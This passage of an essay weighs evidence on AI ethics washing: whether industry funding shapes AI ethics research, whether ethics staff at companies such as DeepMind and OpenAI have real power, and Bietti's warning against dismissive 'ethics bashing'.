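DeepMind's unit had outside advisers, called Fellows, paid for citizens' juries and published a list of principles, so it partly met the tests on participation and standards. But the Fellows could only advise, and DeepMind announced no independent body with power over the unit or the company. OpenAI did better on explaining its decisions when it released GPT-2, but like DeepMind, it judged its own work.

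### Does company money shape research?

Ochigame argued that technology companies had used a small part of their budgets to influence a whole academic field. He listed research centres that had industry funding or leaders from industry, including New York University's AI Now Institute, which received some funding from Microsoft, Google and DeepMind. The first director of a $27 million fund for AI ethics, run mainly from MIT and Harvard, had led Google's public policy work on AI. In his view, most well-funded research favoured adjusting controversial technologies over restricting them by law. He conceded that some of it was useful, especially in the humanities and social sciences.

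A donor can influence research by choosing which questions to fund, even without asking for a particular result. The counts by Strauss and colleagues are consistent with this, since companies published little about some of the harms their products might cause. But universities also neglected several of the same subjects, and academics may depend on company money too. The counts don't compare funded and unfunded researchers, so they can't be used to separate the effect of money from that of researchers' own interests.

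AI Now is also a counterexample to a strict version of the funding argument. Metcalf and colleagues report that at the institute's 2018 symposium, the human rights lawyer Philip Alston joked that he wanted to "strangle ethics" because it was so vague compared with human rights. The institute had received money from DeepMind but still gave a platform to someone who rejected the whole approach, though one speaker does not prove that it was independent.

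A company has more direct influence over research by its own employees, because it can choose the subject and review the paper. Brundage complained of publication limits at OpenAI, and Strauss and colleagues cite similar restrictions at Google DeepMind. These cases are better evidence of company influence than the list of grants.

### Do ethics staff have power?

In the journal issue *Technology Ethics in Action* (2021), legal scholar Elettra Bietti listed company practices that critics call ethics washing. These included hiring in-house philosophers "who have little power to shape internal company policies" and choosing employees who would not question how the company worked. In the same issue, Ben Green of the University of Michigan argued that technology ethics was often vague and toothless, and named DeepMind among the companies with ethics teams or advisory boards.

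The interview studies support this claim more strongly than the other two. Metcalf et al. and Ali et al. both interviewed staff who had to persuade product teams because they could not give them orders. Neither sample included OpenAI, and neither study identifies any participant as being from DeepMind. Still, neither laboratory announced that its policy or ethics staff could stop a project, which is consistent with the interviews.

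But employees without formal authority could still have influence. Ali and colleagues rejected what they called an "overly simplistic" reading of ethics washing, because their interviewees sometimes changed products by finding allies or showing that an ethical problem was also a quality problem. Success depended on who happened to be involved. A few interviewees worked at companies that required an assessment at the start of each project and sent sensitive projects to a committee for approval. Those who had seen this system generally liked it, and it relied less on one employee's courage.

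For *Constructing Commercial Data Ethics*, Taylor and Dencik (2020) interviewed activists, scholars and people from industry, and found that companies varied considerably in how they used ethics. OpenAI's policy staff helped plan the release of GPT-2 and led the lab's first system cards, so they probably had more influence than many of the ethics staff in the interview studies. In 2019, OpenAI was a small research laboratory with no commercial product, and it had said publicly that it expected to publish less for safety and security reasons. A team at a large company with quarterly sales targets would find it harder to influence a release in this way.

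### Bietti's warning about "ethics bashing"

Bietti (2020) criticised companies but also thought that some of their critics had gone too far. In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing*, she used "ethics bashing" to mean dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse the word "ethics". She identified three misunderstandings behind it: that ethics is merely a way to cover up bad behaviour, that it is an alternative to political action, and that it is too academic for practical problems.

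Her longer 2021 article used the example of surveillance to show what philosophy can add. People may object to surveillance because those who feel watched censor themselves, because the data can lead to discrimination, or because secret monitoring fails to treat people with respect. Each objection leads to a different policy. The first might allow uses of data that help people pursue worthwhile goals, the second calls for measures to reduce harm, and the third could justify a complete ban. People who say only that surveillance "feels creepy" can't tell which policy to support.

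In *Ethics-washing and Us-washing*, Harcourt (2026), interim director of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, accepts that people should challenge superficial ethical labels. But he argues that people can also use criticism of AI to hide their own responsibility for the values and behaviour that AI systems embody.

Bietti defended philosophy but concluded that company ethics programmes were by and large wrong, because ethics loses moral value when people do it for reputation or profit. She wanted ethics to develop outside companies, and thought an ethics board's membership mattered less than whether its decisions could restrain the company. Gabriel's paper on values shows why philosophical arguments and company conduct need to be judged separately. Readers can judge the paper's arguments for themselves, even though DeepMind employed him, but a good argument about fair principles does not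 show that DeepMind followed them.
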